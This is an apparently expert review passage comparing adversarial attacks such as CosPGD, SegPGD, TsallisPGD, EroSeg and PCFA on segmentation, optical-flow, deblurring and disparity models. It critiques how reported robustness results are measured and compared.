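| Attack | Rank by mIoU | Rank by pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| CosPGD | 2.57 | 2.81 |
| MaskedPGD (masked cross-entropy) | 2.76 | 2.43 |
| SegPGD | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| JSPGD (Jensen-Shannon) | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| PGD | 5.86 | 5.95 |

CosPGD came second by mIoU, but how it compared with SegPGD depended on how robust the model was. CosPGD beat SegPGD in all 12 settings with undefended or weakly defended models. In the nine settings with the robust models of Croce and colleagues, SegPGD won six, CosPGD won two, and they tied once. SegPGD's lead in those six was never more than one point. When Croce and colleagues repeated their own attacks with three random seeds, the mIoU had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, so several of these wins may be chance. CosPGD and SegPGD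 therefore seem about equally strong against robust models after 300 iterations.

Matyasko and colleagues included the plain masked loss in their comparison but left out the balanced one, which was designed to lower mIoU. In a rough comparison using published scores for the same nine robust settings, the balanced loss has a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven, including 6.7% against 9.7% on the UPerNet at 12/255. TsallisPGD is probably the best single choice for pixel accuracy, but it ranks first by mIoU only among the six attacks in the table.

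Matyasko and colleagues also combined several runs with different fixed values of $q$. On the UPerNet at 12/255, the best single value left 10.2%, while the combination left 7.3%. Different weightings evidently break different images, so testing with a second loss can reveal more failures. Halmosi and colleagues found the same with their set of ten attacks, where no single attack dominated and the best one changed with the model.

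EroSeg, a second attack from 2026, targets pixels in nearly the opposite order. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*. It begins with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, then spreads to more confident ones. They reason that low-confidence pixels flip easily, and that flipping them removes context that helps the model classify their neighbours correctly. The threshold at step $t$ is $1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$, so it is already 0.91 at the first step and 0.996 at the fifth. After that, EroSeg is close to the masked cross-entropy, with more weight on foreground objects than on background.

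Song and colleagues report that EroSeg beat PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on undefended DeepLabV3 and PSPNet models at every length from 3 to 50 iterations. It brought the mIoU below 5% after 7 iterations and below 3% after 10. But CosPGD did better than that in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, bringing the mIoU below 2.2% in 5 iterations on the same two architectures. The settings may explain the difference. Song and colleagues give α as 0.001, and if that is the step size, ten steps cover only about a third of the 8/255 budget. There is little reason to replace CosPGD with EroSeg until someone runs both with well-tuned steps on robust models.

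### Training with CosPGD

Developers can also use an attack to generate images for adversarial training. Agnihotri and colleagues trained two networks on PASCAL VOC with three-step attacks at 8/255, then attacked each with 100 iterations of CosPGD. The remaining mIoU (in %) was:

| Training attack | UNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| PGD | 6.29 | 13.07 |
| SegPGD | 7.28 | 12.78 |
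| CosPGD | 30.55 | 13.05 |

This is a very large gain for the UNet, and it was about as large when the attack was PGD or SegPGD. DeepLabV3 shows essentially no gain over plain PGD. Song and colleagues later trained DeepLabV3 and PSPNet with seven-step attacks and tested them with 20 iterations of PGD. On PASCAL VOC, DeepLabV3 scored 25.1% whether it was trained with CosPGD or PGD, and PSPNet scored 19.0% with CosPGD and 18.0% with PGD, so the UNet result looks like the exception.

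Even these scores may be too high, because a short test can greatly overstate robustness. Agnihotri and colleagues tested a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, an adversarial-training method from 2021, after correcting the method's published test code, which treated images on a 0–255 scale as if they ran from 0 to 1. Ten iterations of CosPGD at 8/255 left an mIoU of 23.0%. Croce and colleagues reduced the mIoU of a DDC-AT PSPNet to 3.2% with 300 iterations of their weaker sigmoid version of CosPGD, and to 0.0% with SEA.

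Halmosi and colleagues found a likely cause in the training batches. Under their ten attacks, every model trained on batches that were half clean and half adversarial had an mIoU near zero. Agnihotri and colleagues used such batches for DeepLabV3, so its 13% could well fall to near zero under a stronger test. The UNet's 30.55% also needs a stronger test before anyone relies on it.

Better starting weights seem more likely to improve robustness than a better training attack. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in adversarial training and got no improvement over cross-entropy. But when they started a UPerNet from an already robust image classifier, its mIoU under SEA at 8/255 rose from 28.2% to 34.6% with the same number of training epochs.

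Halmosi and colleagues attacked that model at 8/255 and measured an mIoU of 32.8% with the standard formula, which pools pixels across images, but only 13.2% when they computed the score for each image and then averaged. Under attack, the model still segments large objects but misses small ones, which contribute few pixels to the pooled score. A tester who cares about small objects, such as distant pedestrians, should report both figures.

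## Testing optical flow and other regression models

Errors in optical flow are a matter of degree, so CosPGD has no one-hot label to compare with the model's output. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore apply the softmax to both the predicted and target flow vectors and take the cosine similarity of the results. Their main test is a targeted attack that pushes the predicted flow towards zero at every pixel. Targeted attacks need no ground truth, which is useful because the true flow for the test images of KITTI 2015 and Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, is not public.

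### What the weight measures in a flow vector

Let $u$ and $v$ be the horizontal and vertical parts of the predicted flow, in pixels. Adding the same amount to both leaves their softmax unchanged, so the weight can depend only on the difference $d = u - v$. For a zero target, the softmax of the target is (0.5, 0.5), and one minus the cosine becomes

$$w = 1 - \frac{\cosh(d/2)}{\sqrt{\cosh d}}.$$

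This is a calculation from the published formula, and it assumes that the softmax runs over the two flow components. The package documentation from Agnihotri and colleagues does not name the axis, so a tester should check it in the code of `cospgd_scale`. Some values:

| Predicted flow (u, v) | Error to the zero target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 0.26 |
| (10, 0) | 10.00 | 0.29 |
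| (5, −5) | 7.07 | 0.29 |
| (5, 4) | 6.40 | 0.09 |
| (5, 5) | 7.07 | 0 |

For horizontal motion, the weight suits a targeted attack because it favors pixels whose predicted flow is far from the target. If the loss is the end-point error (epe), its gradient with respect to the flow vector has length 1 however large the error is, so plain PGD weights a pixel whose flow is 0.1 pixels from the target the same as one whose flow is 10 pixels away. CosPGD gives the more distant one over 200 times as much weight. Beyond about 3 pixels the weight hardly changes, so it mainly separates pixels whose flow is already close to the target from all the others.

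The last row shows a defect. Content that moves right and down by equal amounts gets no weight, while content that moves right and up gets almost the maximum, although both are equally far from the target. Letting gradients flow through the weight doesn't help, because the weight is at its minimum there and so its gradient is zero. When a camera moves forward, the scene moves outwards from a point near the horizon, so this diagonal motion should occur mostly in the lower right and upper left of the image. Colour changes aimed at neighbouring pixels can also change the predictions for these pixels, which regain weight once $u$ and $v$ differ. It would still be worth plotting the error that remains after an attack as a function of $u - v$.

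Using the cosine of the raw flow vectors would not solve this. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) used that cosine as the loss itself to train adversarial patches, small printable images that disturb the flow around them. Minimizing it reverses the direction of the original flow. But the raw cosine ignores length, so (1, 0) and (10, 0) count as equal. It is also undefined for a zero vector, so it can't be used with the usual target of zero flow.

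### Targeted attacks on RAFT

Despite the defect, CosPGD does well in the targeted tests. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT, a widely used flow network, under an ℓ∞ budget. The remaining epe to the zero target (lower is stronger) was:

| Dataset | Attack | 3 iterations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 2015 | PGD | 20.7 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| KITTI 2015 | CosPGD | 20.6 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
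| Sintel (clean) | PGD | 8.3 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Sintel (clean) | CosPGD | 8.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

On KITTI, CosPGD gets closer to the target in 20 iterations than PGD does in 40. On Sintel's "final" version, which adds effects such as motion blur, the distance to the target after 40 iterations is 2.6 with PGD and 1.3 with CosPGD.

In the table, the gap between CosPGD and PGD opens at around 10 iterations, which fits the formula. Early in the attack, the predicted flow at most pixels is far from zero, so these pixels have nearly the same weight, about 0.29, and CosPGD behaves much like PGD. The two should separate only once the flow at many pixels is within a few pixels of the target. SegPGD, which sorts pixels by whether they match the target exactly, never ends up more than 0.6 pixels from PGD.

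These results all come from one undefended network, so they are little evidence of how well CosPGD would work against a flow model trained to resist attacks.

### No advantage over PCFA

PGD is a weak baseline for optical flow, because a specialised attack already exists. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) proposed PCFA, which is designed to do the greatest possible damage within an ℓ2 budget, not to be practical in the real world. It minimises the epe to a target flow and weights every pixel equally. To keep colours valid, it optimises an unrestricted variable and converts it to a colour with a function whose output always lies in the allowed range.

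Agnihotri and colleagues ran CosPGD and PCFA for 20 iterations with PCFA's settings, on four networks and three sets of images. The target was either zero flow or the reverse of the original flow. On KITTI with the zero target, RAFT's remaining error was 29.09 under CosPGD and 29.17 under PCFA. Over all 24 combinations, each attack came closer to the target 11 times and they tied twice, with no gap larger than 0.2 pixels. These results give no reason to replace PCFA in an ℓ2 test.

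The similar results with the zero target are weak evidence on their own, because both attacks moved RAFT's flow less than 4 pixels on average from its original flow. With the reversed target, the attacks moved it about 18 pixels, and their results were still nearly equal, at 48.83 and 48.93.

The same results show why a tester shouldn't rank models by their error to the target. SpyNet, an older flow network, ended 9.0 pixels from zero and RAFT ended 29.1 from it, but this doesn't show that RAFT is about three times as robust, because SpyNet started much closer to the target. SpyNet's attacked flow was only 5.3 pixels from its original flow, so the original averaged at most 14.3 pixels in length (9.0 plus 5.3), while RAFT's averaged at least 25.3.

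Scheurer and colleagues measure robustness as the end-point error (EPE) between the flows a model predicts before and after the attack, and report accuracy against the ground truth separately. On KITTI's training images, SpyNet has an error of 24.0 pixels without an attack, while the newer network GMA has 0.6. A tester who measured only the error against the ground truth under attack would find it hard to tell a model that was already inaccurate from one that the attack had broken.

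### Untargeted attacks and the spread of errors

CosPGD loses its advantage over PGD in untargeted attacks. On RAFT and KITTI 2015, Agnihotri and colleagues found very similar epe values for the two at every number of iterations. They point out that an attack can raise the average error equally well by changing the predictions slightly at many pixels or drastically at a few. A targeted attack has to change nearly all of them, because no pixel can contribute more than its own distance to the target, a limit that doesn't apply to untargeted attacks on the epe.

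The weight may also be part of the problem. Suppose the true flow is (10, 0). A prediction of (60, 0) is wrong by 50 pixels but still gets a weight of 1, because both vectors have a softmax close to (1, 0). A prediction of (10, 50) is just as wrong and gets a weight close to 0. CosPGD therefore keeps attacking some pixels whose predictions are already badly wrong, which is the problem it was meant to fix in PGD.

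The first version of the CosPGD paper reported a very different result. After 40 untargeted iterations on the same network and dataset, the epe was 116.3 for CosPGD and 12.9 for PGD. That version used a step size of 0.15 for CosPGD, five times the budget of 0.03, whereas the conference version uses 0.01. The larger step probably explains at least part of the ninefold gap, so the older figures shouldn't be cited as evidence for the weighting.

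CosPGD and PGD produced similar average errors, but CosPGD had a lower epe-f1-all, the share of pixels with a large error. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that PGD changes the flow drastically in a small region, while CosPGD changes it moderately over a larger one.

A lower share of large errors doesn't show that an attack spreads its damage evenly, and it can indicate the opposite. Suppose two attacks both have an average epe of 10 pixels, and errors above 3 pixels count as large. If 80% of pixels have large errors under attack A, those errors average about 12 pixels. If only 50% do under attack B, their errors must average at least 17 pixels, because the other half of the image can contribute at most 3 pixels each. Attack B's damage is therefore more concentrated, despite its lower share. A lower share suggests an even spread only when the average error is small, so that many pixels can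 sit just below the cut-off. In the first version's PGD runs, the average rose from 2.0 pixels at 3 iterations to 12.9 at 40, so a lower share could indicate an even spread at the start of an attack and concentrated damage at the end.

The conference paper defines an outlier as a pixel whose error exceeds 3 pixels or 5% of the true motion, whereas KITTI's standard rule requires the error to exceed both. For example, an error of 2 pixels on a true motion of 20 pixels is an outlier under the paper's definition but not under KITTI's.

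Error maps for four randomly chosen images are better evidence. They show how much each pixel's error changed after 40 iterations, and the changes under CosPGD do cover more of the image. But each map is divided by the largest error in its image, so a single extreme pixel can make all the others look unaffected. I think the even spread is plausible but unproven. Reporting the median end-point error and the share of pixels with errors above several cut-offs, say 1, 3, 10 and 30 pixels, would settle the question with little extra work.

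### Image restoration

Restoration models output a cleaned-up image, so the prediction at each pixel is a colour. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in decibels of how close the output is to the true image. A stronger attack leaves a lower PSNR. Agnihotri and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on deblurring models with the GoPro dataset of blurred photographs:

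| Model | Attack | 5 iterations | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | PGD | 11.41 | 9.04 | 7.58 |
| Restormer | CosPGD | 11.36 | 9.05 | 7.59 |
| NAFNet | PGD | 10.27 | 8.66 | 5.95 |
| NAFNet | CosPGD | 8.67 | 6.68 | 5.81 |
| NAFNet, adversarially trained | PGD | 15.76 | 13.91 | 12.73 |
| NAFNet, adversarially trained | CosPGD | 17.33 | 14.68 | 12.30 |

CosPGD is clearly stronger than PGD on the ordinary NAFNet, where 5 iterations do as much damage as 10 of PGD, though the gap has almost closed by 20. The two attacks do equally well on Restormer and on "Baseline", the simpler network from which NAFNet was developed. On the adversarially trained NAFNet, PGD is stronger at 5 and 10 iterations. In denoising, the two attacks perform alike on both Baseline and NAFNet.

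If the softmax runs over three colour values between 0 and 1, the untargeted weight never falls below about 0.67, even when the model outputs pure red where the truth is cyan. Between two shades of grey it is always 1, so a black pixel that should be white keeps its full weight. With weights this similar, CosPGD should be almost the same attack as PGD and give about the same results. The NAFNet results are therefore puzzling in both directions, and someone should repeat them with several random starts before crediting the alignment weight with the gain.

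Agnihotri and colleagues draw a practical lesson from NAFNet, which looked about as robust as Baseline under PGD until 20 iterations but proved weaker under CosPGD after 3. A tester could also have found this weakness by running PGD for longer.

### Disparity and the 2025 benchmarks

Disparity estimation compares the two images of a stereo camera and outputs how far each pixel shifts between them, which can be used to compute depth. CosPGD's weighting fails here because disparity is a single number per pixel, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The cosine is then 1 everywhere, so an untargeted CosPGD attack is identical to PGD, while a targeted one gives every pixel a weight of zero and therefore has no gradient to follow.

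The first version of the CosPGD paper nevertheless reported a large gain on STTR-light, a transformer-based stereo network. After 40 iterations, the error was 343 pixels under CosPGD and 104 under PGD. A cosine computed pixel by pixel cannot produce that difference, so either the code computed the cosine along another axis, such as a row of the image, or the larger step size caused the gain.

*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a robustness benchmark for disparity models that includes CosPGD among its five attacks. Its default target is a disparity of zero, which would place the whole scene infinitely far away. Before using this target, a tester should check that CosPGD's weights are not all zero and that they differ between pixels.

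DispBench's main findings concern image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, not attacks. On FlyingThings3D, a synthetic dataset, the newer transformer models STTR and STTR-light were more accurate on clean images than two older convolutional networks, but were less robust to snow, frost and fog. Performance under corruption on this dataset did not correlate with performance on KITTI 2015's real street scenes, which is a reason to test on real images as well.

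Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025) carried out a much larger survey of optical flow models, *FlowBench*, with two of PCFA's developers. They tested 57 trained models on three datasets, with nine attacks and 23 kinds of corruption. The methods with the best scores on standard benchmarks were consistently unreliable under attack or corruption, so a model with a good epe on clean images still needs a robustness test.
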